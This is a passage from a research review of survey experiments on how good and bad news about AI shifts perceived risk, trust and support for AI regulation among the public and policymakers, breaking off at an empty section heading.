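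One result does look like a spillover from the good news. People who had read about energy-efficient buildings said they were more likely to buy a chatbot subscription, by 8.0 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people lump very different technologies together as "AI". If so, a story about a drug-finding program could also affect how people see chatbots. But the same readers did not expect to use chatbots any more than other people did, as they probably would have if the story had improved their view of chatbots. With this many questions, one or two will show an effect by chance, so the subscription result is only weak evidence of a spillover.

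Positive messages may have slightly reduced support for regulation, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say that they did, as the paper's abstract does. Support was 4.2 points lower than the comparison group's average of 41.7. The p-value was 0.069 on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and is therefore easier to pass. It would be about 0.14 on an ordinary two-sided test. Brodeur and colleagues had registered their prediction in advance, which is a fair reason to use a one-sided test. When they looked at the two versions of the positive message separately, the one attributed to a news article lowered support by 6.0 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.034.

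Support for regulation rose 5.4 points after the bad news and fell 4.2 points after the good news. Only the rise was statistically significant, but the two changes are nearly the same size, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The results therefore don't show that only bad news affects support.

Good news had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, understandably, since readers had just read that AI saves energy in buildings, which is a good argument for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling. They could have come to support the subsidies without feeling any differently about AI or its risks.

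### Positive headlines and catastrophic risk

Unlike the experiments on energy and general benefits, the largest set of experiments included questions about catastrophic AI risk. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three studies in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation.

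The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines about AI's beneficial capabilities, each with a short lead text. Another read five about threats to humanity's existence, and another five about immediate harms. The last group read no headlines. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

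The questions were also unusually good. In the third study, 4,800 participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. For each, they said whether AI could cause it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The likelihood question avoids most of the ambiguity of the word "risky". The second study also measured feelings towards AI and support for AI policies, so in principle it covers every step from a positive message to a policy preference.

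The article does not report how much the positive headlines changed ratings of catastrophic or immediate risk. A chart shows the average ratings of all four groups in the third study, but the text gives only the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The data are public, so researchers could calculate the missing figures without recruiting new participants. This is probably the cheapest way at the moment to learn something about the affect heuristic and AI.

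Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first study and 0.25 in their third. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of tests. Reading about extinction therefore did not make people less worried about bias and misinformation, and may have made them slightly more worried. This would fit either a general bad feeling about AI or the reasonable thought that a system powerful enough to threaten humanity could also do smaller harms.

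Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, so a positive story may have more room to reduce worry about scams or job losses than about extinction. A finding of no effect on extinction ratings would therefore be hard to interpret unless enough participants were worried about extinction to begin with.

### Feelings about AI news

A benefit story has to make people feel better about AI before that feeling can affect anything else. For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025), Nikolova and Angrisani asked 1,491 American adults in spring 2024 how they felt after reading three short excerpts from real news, one each about language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half of them read about AI and the other half about scientific advances that did not involve AI. The medical excerpt, for example, was about either an algorithm that detects cervical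 cancer from images or an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer.

People trusted the AI advances less in every field, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. Participants also said separately whether each excerpt made them feel excited and whether it made them feel afraid. In medicine, differences in excitement could statistically account for about half of the trust gap, and differences in fear for less than a tenth. In language, where the excerpt was about the models behind ChatGPT, fear mattered slightly more than excitement.

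This suggests that good medical news produces less enthusiasm when AI gets the credit, but it doesn't suggest that such news frightens people. If so, the first step in the causal chain may be weaker for AI than for other medical advances. The comparison is rough because the excerpts differed in much more than whether they involved AI. Many readers find a treatment more exciting than a test. On relationships, the AI excerpt described chatbot companions such as Replika, while the other explained the role of hormones in romantic love. People may well distrust artificial girlfriends and boyfriends without distrusting AI research. The experiment also had no group that read nothing and no question about risk, so it can't show whether reading about the cancer-detecting algorithm made anyone more or less worried about AI.

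*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) used material closer to a real benefit story. In August 2025, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which an AI chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, including how AI could support people and benefit society. The other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who is accountable for mistakes. People who read the progress version trusted the AI more.

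Another 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and rated their fear and hope straight afterwards. They then talked to a chatbot about a different subject, devices that connect the brain to a computer, and rated the chatbot. Those who had read the progress version were less afraid, and people who were less afraid rated the chatbot more favourably. Reading about one use of AI may therefore have influenced judgments of another by changing how afraid people felt, which is the kind of process the affect heuristic describes.

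But neither experiment had a group that read a neutral article, so the difference in fear could mean that the progress version calmed people, that the risk version alarmed them, or both. Bad news had a much stronger effect in the experiments that did have a comparison group, so alarm seems at least as likely an explanation as calming. Trusting a chatbot also doesn't imply seeing little risk from AI, since a person can trust a chatbot's account of brain implants and still think that AI will put millions out of work.

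### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people either a true story about someone AI has helped, such as Kyra's patient testimonial, or hopeful fiction about a future with AI, and then asked them to rate AI's risks separately. The claim that vivid stories of AI's benefits lower perceived risk therefore rests on studies of other technologies and on experiments with AI that measured something else.

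*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the communications research group FrameWorks Institute, describes experiments with 7,867 American adults. Although the report is recent, the experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when many participants would have had little or no experience of chatbots. Almost all the messages dealt with bias and other harms. The most hopeful ones asked readers to picture a future in which companies are open about their data and AI improves everyone's life, but even these mentioned the harm that AI does to Black, Brown and low-income communities. FrameWorks published no results for these hopeful messages. Participants had to keep each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, which was an advantage over the Georgia State experiment because there was no need to exclude people who had skipped past the text.

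| Experiment | People | Good-news message | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news | Separate rating of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 | One sentence | Support for AI +0.09 on a 0–4 scale (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) | No |
| Georgia State University | 3,036 | 426-word article on several benefits | "Benefits outweigh risks" +0.24 on a 1–7 scale; no drop in support for regulation | −0.67; support for regulation +0.21 | No |
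| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Paragraph on energy savings in buildings | Impact on humanity +1.8 on a −100 to 100 scale (could be chance); support for regulation −4.2 (could be chance) | −10.5; support for regulation +5.4 | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Five headlines | Effect on risk ratings not reported | AI's capability to cause catastrophe +0.28 and +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | Yes |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 | Three news excerpts | Less trust than in non-AI advances | Not tested | No |
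| Silva Luna and colleagues | 862 and 868 | News article stressing progress | More trust or less fear than with the risk version | No neutral group to compare with | No, but fear measured |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 | None without harms | Not tested | Better understanding of bias from some messages | No |

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group a published story like the one about the man with Castleman's disease, a second group a dry summary of that story, and a third an unrelated text, then ask all three groups questions like those Hoes and Gilardi used. The main obstacle is sample size. If the story adds 0.1 standard deviations to the effect of the summary, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

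They could also add a group that imagines being helped by AI, using the system that Ashkinaze and colleagues built to help people write stories about their own lives. In their experiments on science funding and satellite security, the system made an issue feel closer even to participants with an unfavourable view of AI. This is encouraging because people who dislike AI are the most likely to resist a story about its benefits, and the experiment would be hard to interpret if it lost their attention.

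### Why bad news moves people more

In the Georgia State experiment, the risks article moved opinion two to three times as far as the benefits article. In the energy experiment, bad news moved views of AI's impact on the environment about 1.4 times as far as good news, and only bad news clearly affected views of AI's impact on humanity. These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that good news will make the public complacent about AI, at least if people hear both good and bad news.

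The pattern has exceptions. In 2020, the praise and the warning had effects of the same size. In the energy experiment, good news had more than twice the effect of bad news on support for subsidies. It also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while bad news did not make them less interested. So people can respond more to good news than to bad when the question closely matches the good news.

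Brodeur and colleagues think their result may be largely due to how closely each text matched the question. Their good news was about buildings, and it strongly affected answers about heating systems. Their bad news was about AI as a whole, mentioned ChatGPT and compared AI with entire countries, and it strongly affected answers about AI's impact on humanity. Equally broad good news, such as a claim that AI will speed up most medical research, might have affected answers about humanity just as strongly.

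Differences in breadth are a less convincing explanation for the Georgia State results, because both articles covered the same topics at about the same length. The articles may still have differed in strength. Readers may find the claim that facial recognition will make streets safer vague or even sinister, while they can easily picture machines making serious medical errors. To compare good and bad news fairly, researchers would first have to find messages that people consider equally strong, for instance by asking a separate group how good or bad each claim would be if it were true. Removing hurried readers could also have produced the whole asymmetry, even if the articles were equally strong.

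Better evidence for a real asymmetry comes from outside AI. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, risk information had a much larger spillover than benefit information. The energy experiment shows a similar contrast. After bad news, views of AI's impact on humanity shifted 36% as much as views of its impact on the environment, compared with 9% after good news. The 9% figure is very uncertain, though, and the data are still just about compatible with good news carrying over at the same rate as bad news.

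One reason could be that bad news is better evidence than good news about whether a technology is safe overall. A technology is safe only if it is safe in every important respect, so a single serious danger is enough to show that it isn't, but a single benefit can't show that it is. A bridge with one badly cracked support is dangerous however sound the others are, and an inspector who finds one sound support has learned little about the bridge. On this view, people who respond more strongly to bad news about AI are reasoning sensibly rather than showing bias.

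Newness may also matter, because a message that repeats what people already believe gives them little reason to change their minds. Chuan and colleagues found in 2019 that major American newspapers had discussed AI's benefits more than its risks over the previous decade, so the warnings may have been newer to readers. This explanation has become weaker as coverage of AI's dangers has grown. If it is right, bad news should have less of an advantage in experiments run today, and a surprising benefit should influence people more than a familiar one.

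Readers might also discount good news because they suspect someone is trying to sell them something. The energy experiment provides little support for this, since it made almost no difference whether the information came from scientists or the news. But neither source profits from AI. The same paragraph might have been less persuasive coming from a company that sells AI systems, and none of these experiments tested that.

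Loss aversion, the finding that losing a sum of money feels worse than gaining the same sum feels good, explains less here than people sometimes suppose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic experiments concerned choices between gambles with known odds, whereas the AI experiments mostly measured beliefs about a future whose odds nobody knows. Loss aversion might explain why someone would give up a possible cure to avoid a possible disaster, but not why they would come to think the disaster more likely.

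*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a survey in which perceived benefits were more closely tied than perceived risks to how much people valued AI overall, among both experts and the public. The greater effect of bad news in the experiments therefore probably has more to do with how people revise their opinions than with how they weigh risks against benefits to begin with.

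All of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of a single message. Outside the laboratory, opinion also depends on how often people see good and bad news about AI and how long they remember it. A frightening article may have a stronger immediate effect than an encouraging one, but a person who reads about a new medical success every week and a disaster twice a year could still end up less worried about AI.

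## From risk judgments to support for regulation

People who see more danger in AI tend to want more control over it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, measured the strength of this tendency among 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States and future generations. In the same way, they measured support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning its most advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans, along with data centres large enough to train it.

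The correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60 for slowing AI down and 0.64 for bans. Part of each correlation reflects other differences between people, such as age or trust in AI companies. After adjusting for these, perceived risk one standard deviation higher was associated with support that was 0.49 standard deviations higher for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher for bans.

These figures probably overstate how much a change in perceived risk would change someone's views on policy. A person who already wants to stop AI companies may call AI dangerous because that supports the policy. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement. All four risk statements and all three ban statements were worded in the same direction, so this habit alone would produce a correlation between them. One of the three statements about slowing down was worded in the opposite direction, which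 partly cancels the effect of this habit, and the correlation between risk judgments and support for slowing down was slightly weaker.

Even if taken at face value, the relationship implies that a message about AI's benefits would reduce support for slowing AI down only slightly. Texts about the benefits of nuclear power and other technologies lowered perceived risk by about half a point on a ten-point scale, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale like this survey's. If a message about AI did the same, perceived risk would fall by 0.2 standard deviations. Support for slowing AI down would then fall by 0.2 × 0.49, or 0.1 standard deviations, which is 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. The Georgia State experiment found no drop in support for regulation after its article on AI's benefits, but it had only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

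A heartening story could also affect support for regulation through trust. Bullock and colleagues found that, with perceived risk held constant, people who trusted chatbots and other AI systems more were less supportive of both slowdowns and bans, and people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowdowns. A story about a company's model diagnosing a sick child might raise trust in the company, and so weaken support for regulating it, even if readers still think AI is just as dangerous. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of both policies, but only after statistical adjustments. Before those adjustments, the study's main measure of trust in government was almost unrelated to support for either policy.

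### Seeing benefits and still wanting rules

A story about a cure will probably change what people think of AI's benefits more than what they think of its risks. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how this might affect support for regulation, and it suggests that perceived benefit has little to do with views on regulation. If people who see large benefits did generally oppose regulation, such stories could weaken support for it whether or not they changed perceived risk.

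In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults, along with 425 students who had just finished a master's-level AI course at Georgia Tech. Respondents said how much AI would benefit them and how much it would benefit society. They also said whether they supported using AI, managing it carefully, and having the government regulate it. They then answered the same five questions about particular uses, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Before answering about each use, they read two or three sentences giving an advantage of it and a worry about it.

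The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions at once. In the model, people's backgrounds and values influence how much benefit they see in AI, and all three influence their support for using and governing AI. The values were individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and suspicion of new technology.

People who saw more benefit in AI were much more likely to support using it, but perceived benefit was far less strongly related to support for careful management or government regulation. The full model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. It explained 19% without the links from perceived benefit to support, and only 8% without the links from values. The comparison is rough, because the model's other estimates change to compensate when a link is removed. Still, it suggests that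 views on regulating AI come mostly from broader values, such as how far people think the government should interfere in private life.

The result is more useful here because the model left out perceived risk. If perceived benefit lowers perceived risk, and lower perceived risk weakens support for regulation, then people who see more benefit should support regulation less. A weak link between perceived benefit and support for regulation suggests that at least one of those steps is weak for AI, unless another factor is masking the effect.

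People who expect AI to become extremely powerful may expect both large benefits and large dangers, and want strict rules for that reason, while people who think AI is mostly hype may expect little of either and see no need for rules. These differences would create a positive relationship between perceived benefit and support for regulation, which could cancel out any drop in support caused by good news about AI. The researchers also had to assume that perceived benefit affects support and not the reverse, and they describe the evidence for including those links as mixed. A survey taken at a single time can't settle whether that assumption is correct or whether opposing effects are canceling out.

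Comparisons between groups also suggest that people who see more benefit in AI don't want less regulation. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, and their support for using it was 1.17 points higher. Yet they supported government regulation about as much as the public did (a difference of 0.02 points) and supported careful management 0.28 points more. Among the public, people with higher incomes and those living in cities saw more benefit for themselves and were also more likely to want regulation. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit and wanted less regulation. These groups differ in many other ways, and the students were younger, more often male and more liberal than the public. But many people are clearly both enthusiastic about AI and in favor of government regulation.

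O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that making the public more aware of AI's effects might not change views on governance much, because those views depend little on things that are easy to change, such as perceived benefit. If they are right, a story about a cure would mainly increase support for using AI in hospitals. The results on energy-efficient buildings fit this conclusion, since good news clearly raised support for subsidies but had a smaller, uncertain effect on support for regulation.

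However, readers who want cures sooner may oppose a bill that would delay them, even if they support regulation in general when it requires no sacrifice from them. Questions about regulation in general would miss this effect. They might also miss differences between uses, because people supported government regulation of autonomous weapons and crime prediction more strongly than regulation of AI as a whole. A medical story could weaken support for medical rules without changing support for rules on weapons.

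The surveys also predate ChatGPT, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found that many respondents were both hopeful and fearful about AI. It linked awareness of European AI rules to interest in the subject, and support for regulation to trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions.

### Hope that the problem has a solution

The link between perceived risk and support for a policy also depends on whether people think the policy would work. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Johanna Roniger describes an experiment she did with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One version focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts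 to reduce them, and the third moved from the dangers to the efforts. A fourth group served as the comparison.

The frightening version raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% in the comparison group. Its readers were also the most supportive of a six-month pause in some AI development, as would be expected if policy views simply followed perceived risk. But all three articles raised support for having a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for this was highest after the hopeful version, though the differences between the articles could be chance.

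A summary under Roniger's post overstates the result by saying that the hopeful appeal created greater support for regulation. The experiment had about 300 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. It shows that a hopeful warning can raise support for an agency, but not that it works better than a frightening one.

Roniger suggests that the hopeful version did well partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This is plausible, since people have little reason to support an agency that can't do anything about the danger. But each emotional tone had only one article, so other differences between the texts could also explain the results. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

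The experiment's hopeful article was about people reducing the dangers of AI, and every version told readers that those dangers could be catastrophic, so the experiment isn't evidence about benefit stories. The story of the man with Castleman's disease doesn't mention a danger for regulation to prevent, and gives no reason to think that regulation would work. The article and the story might both make a reader hopeful, but they could easily have opposite effects on support for regulation.

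Politics can also weaken the link between perceived risk and support for regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans perceived more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. Someone who distrusts federal agencies may be very worried about AI and still not want those agencies to regulate it.

### Speeches and petitions about AI and work

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how optimistic messages affect policy views and political action. They studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a speech about automation and AI in which a fictional politician promised higher productivity and new jobs (the optimistic version), warned of worse conditions and fewer jobs (the pessimistic version), or did both (the balanced version). A comparison group read no speech. Readers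 had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, so they can't simply have skipped it.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI and gave arguments for their answer. They could also support one of three petitions on Change.org, which were again optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

| Change compared with people who read no speech, in percentage points | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
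|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and a large majority still did among those given the optimistic speech. That speech had less than half the effect of the pessimistic one, which fits other experiments on AI in which bad news had the stronger effect. The optimistic speech's effect came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs beforehand, probably because the optimists already believed most of what they heard.

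This is some of the clearest evidence that good news about AI can reduce the demand for political action, but it doesn't show that the affect heuristic is responsible. The speech was about jobs, and people who expect new jobs have less reason to want politicians to protect the old ones. The fictional politician also promised policies to promote AI, so readers were responding to those policies as well as to the good news. The word "intervene" can also include subsidising AI, so some readers may have moved from wanting restrictions to wanting subsidies without changing their answer. If so, the fall of 2.6 points understates how much support for restrictions fell.

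The answers about particular policies fit less well with the idea that optimism weakens support for control. Readers of the optimistic speech became 3.3 points more likely to favour tax credits for innovation, as one would expect, but also slightly more likely to favour constraints on big technology companies, including stronger regulation of AI and social media. The second change was borderline statistically significant, and all three speeches produced a similar one, so perhaps any speech about AI makes people want the government to do something. Still, the optimistic speech didn't make people noticeably less willing to restrain AI companies.

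The petitions measured something closer to political behaviour. In the comparison group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The optimistic speech reduced willingness mainly for the pessimistic petition, by 2.3 points. That might be enough for a company that wanted to avoid regulation, since it doesn't need the public to campaign for AI if fewer people campaign against it. But only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the speeches.

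Battiston and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to AI or automation within five years. The answers didn't differ significantly between the speeches, so policy views may have changed without any change in perceived personal risk, although people could have changed their minds about the risk to other workers. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the differences in demand for intervention had disappeared. The second sample was smaller, and the American election and the collapse of the German government happened between the surveys, but there is no sign that a single speech has a lasting effect.

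Like the experiments with news articles, this one used general claims and not the story of a particular person. In a more vivid experiment, which Battiston and colleagues attribute to Anelli and others (2025), workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. Someone watching a machine do their job may not see this as good news. Stories about cures are less likely to provoke this reaction, because the people in them have usually gained something that nobody else has lost.

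### Emails to state legislators

A benefit story that barely affects the public could still matter if it influences policymakers. The largest experiment on AI stories and policymakers is in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, nearly all of them. They sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

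Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank and linked to its website. Half of each type stressed economic and international competition, and the other half stressed social and ethical questions. The researchers recorded whether anyone at the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with emails that only described the think tank, emails with stories increased engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information increased it by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective, although legislators might have preferred facts on such a technical subject. Emails that emphasized ethics also did as well as those that emphasized economics. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI.

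The percentages are relative, so the absolute effect could be modest. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the plain email, for example, 13 or 14 would have responded to the story. The emails also linked to different things, and a legislator might ignore a think tank's home page but open a story or fact sheet about AI because it is more relevant to the job. The comparison with expert information is fairer, since both emails offered something to read about AI.

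A larger limitation for the question of benefit stories is that the experiment measured attention, not opinion. Schiff and Schiff call the stories at least as persuasive as expert information, but a click shows only that someone, possibly an aide, wanted to know more. Nobody asked the legislators how risky they thought AI was or how they would vote.

The stories also weren't about AI's benefits. One was about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error, and the other was about growing competition between the United States and China. The first describes a harm, so it would presumably make readers more inclined to regulate. The second could make regulation seem like a handicap, but because readers fear a rival, not because they feel good about AI. A story about a cured patient might get as many clicks as either, or it might get fewer if legislators pay more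 attention to problems they may have to solve.

The experiment is evidence that officials will make time for stories. A story that gets a legislator to attend a webinar may influence policy through what the speakers say there, even if it doesn't change how the legislator feels about AI.

### What officials hope and fear

Surveys suggest that many officials were already worried about AI and unsure of their own knowledge. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) by 2050. Their main hopes were for innovation (62%) and transport and infrastructure (51%).

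Surprisingly, 55% of the officials thought AI would make people's physical health worse, and only 25% thought it would improve it. In 2026, the American public was much more hopeful about AI in medical research, though that was a different question asked later. If many officials still doubt that AI will improve health, a story about a cure might affect them more than it affects the public, because it would tell them something they don't already believe.

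Over the year between the surveys, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect to be negative by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. This fits the idea that concern leads to support for regulation, but ChatGPT may have increased both separately. It made AI a subject of daily news, and some officials may have begun to see regulation as a practical matter for the first time.

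Party differences show again that risk judgments don't determine policy views. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most effects of AI, yet 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation in 2023. A year earlier, the figures were 75% and 43%, a gap twice as wide.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports similar views among 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits for innovation were tremendous and any such risks would be fairly easy to deal with. The parties barely differed on this choice, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picking the risks, but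 they differed on how to respond. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted less formal oversight.

Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But this kind of selection is unlikely to explain why the parties agreed on risk and disagreed on policy, and the same pattern appeared in the much larger survey of local officials.

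Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a small, more recent poll of Ohio legislators, taken in March 2026. Most of the 40 who responded used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient, and only 3% said people should avoid it. This had evidently not persuaded most of them that AI needed no rules. Judging from the party figures, only two of the 40, both Republicans, thought that nobody should regulate it. Most of the rest disagreed about whether Congress or the states should do it, and about a fifth were undecided.

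Officials who feel uninformed about AI may be more open to influence. Among the local officials, 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. If people rely on feeling when they know little, as Yudkowsky argued, the uninformed officials may be especially likely to do so. But officials who know they are ill-informed may also ask for advice before deciding. Most of the local officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to learn more.

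### From the public to policymakers

Almost everything known about benefit messages and perceived risk comes from studies of students and members of the public. Whether it applies to officials depends partly on how differently officials and the public respond to experiments in general. To study this, Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) explain in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on citizens in only 19 of 162 comparisons. The result survived many of their checks.

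This makes it unlikely that officials differ from the public by responding only to evidence. In five experiments on another subject, Curtis Bram similarly found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

But a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence of similarity when few officials take part. An experiment with 200 officials and 1,000 citizens could reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it exceeded about 0.4 standard deviations. Benefit messages about AI seem to change opinions by only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Such messages could therefore have no effect on officials, or twice the effect they have on the public, and an experiment of that size would usually find no significant difference. Kertzer's result is a good reason to use findings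 on the public as a starting guess about officials, but not to assume that the effect is the same size.

A vivid story is also likely to affect what officials do less than what they feel. A member of the public answering a survey has only their own impression to go on, but a legislator deciding how to vote hears from staff, lobbyists, party leaders and constituents, some of whom will point out what a heartening story leaves out. Party loyalty also limits how much a change in perceived risk can affect legislators' votes, as it limits the effect on public support for regulation.

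Other features of a legislator's job could make the effect larger. People who want something from a legislator choose which stories to tell, and they can tell them in person and more than once. They can also tie a story to a specific request, such as exempting medical software from a bill, which may be much easier to win than a general change of mind about regulation. The public seldom hears benefit stories this way, so experiments on the public could underestimate the stories' effect on officials.

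Settling the matter would take an experiment that measures decisions. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) used a suitable design, which randomized which state legislators received policy research about pending proposals. Researchers could use the same design to give legislators a patient's story, a dry summary or an unrelated text, a comparison that nobody seems to have tried on the public. They could then record the legislators' estimates of AI's risks and which bills they support. If the affect heuristic is at work, the story should lower estimates of harms that have nothing to do with medicine, and weaken support even for bills that wouldn't delay any treatment. If the legislators turned only against bills that might slow medical AI, they would more likely be weighing a benefit that the story had made them take seriously.

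## Attempts to correct the effect

Researchers have tried several ways to keep feelings and anecdotes from distorting people's judgments, but nearly all the tests concern medicine or charity. Presenting benefits and harms together seems to be the only remedy tested on judgments of AI. Some AI surveys ask separately how likely and how serious a harm would be, but no one has tested whether good news affects answers to these questions less than answers to vaguer ones. Giving people more time to think, showing them graphs, warning them about the bias and asking them to consider the opposite remain untested for AI.

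The same remedies apply to frightening stories. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams is good evidence about facial recognition errors but almost no evidence about whether AI will escape human control. Someone who becomes much more worried about losing control of AI after reading about the arrest needs correcting as much as someone who becomes less worried after reading about a cure.

### More time and more thought

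If people rely on feeling because it is quick, they should rely on it less when they slow down. This fits Finucane and colleagues' finding that the inverse relationship was weaker among students who had no time limit. Skagerlund and colleagues looked at whether the relationship is also weaker among people who tend to check their first thoughts.

Researchers gave 41 students at Linköping University in Sweden the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. The students also rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings for each student.

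The average correlation was −0.54, and it was closer to zero among students who solved more puzzles. The figures imply roughly −0.67 for students who solved none of the three puzzles and −0.45 for those who solved all three, so even the most reflective students showed a clear inverse relationship. General intelligence explained part of the difference. Holding it constant reduced the correlation between puzzle scores and a weaker inverse relationship from 0.44 to 0.32, and with so few students the true adjusted figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6. The students also took tests of working memory, arithmetic and other abilities, and Skagerlund and colleagues describe the study as mainly exploratory.

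It is also unclear whether a weaker inverse relationship meant better judgment. At the extremes, students rated taking cocaine and shoplifting as risky and nearly useless, and drinking water and reading as safe and beneficial, which is presumably right. Someone who thought carefully about each activity would still give risk and benefit ratings with a strong negative correlation.

By contrast, a much larger Swedish study by Sleboda and Lagerkvist found the inverse relationship among people who enjoy thinking, the group in which they had expected it to be weaker. Among the 635 participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about this, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans ranged from −0.60 for vaccination to −0.39 for pesticides across five technologies. Among the 500 who scored lowest, the correlations were all positive, from 0.34 to 0.44.

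Careless answers may largely explain the positive correlations. The low scorers' average ratings of harm and benefit were all around 7 on an 11-point scale, whatever the technology, as they would be if many people ticked roughly the same number for every question. The questionnaire may also have put such people in the low-scoring group. Eighteen of its 30 statements express a dislike of thinking, so a person who ticked "agree" every time would score 84, below the cut-off of about 88. If careless answers do explain the correlations, the study doesn't show that people who dislike thinking judge risk and benefit separately, though it is still evidence that people who like thinking often don't.

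Sleboda and Lagerkvist connect their result with research by Kahan and others, in which people who did better on tests of numeracy and reflection disagreed more about the risks of climate change and nuclear power. One explanation is that people use their reasoning skills to defend what they already believe. If so, asking people to think harder could make both enthusiasts and sceptics more confident in their existing views about whether AI is safe.

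None of these studies gave people good news about a technology and then made some of them think longer before rating its risks. That would be a much more direct test than comparing reflective people with unreflective ones.

### Showing the statistics in a picture

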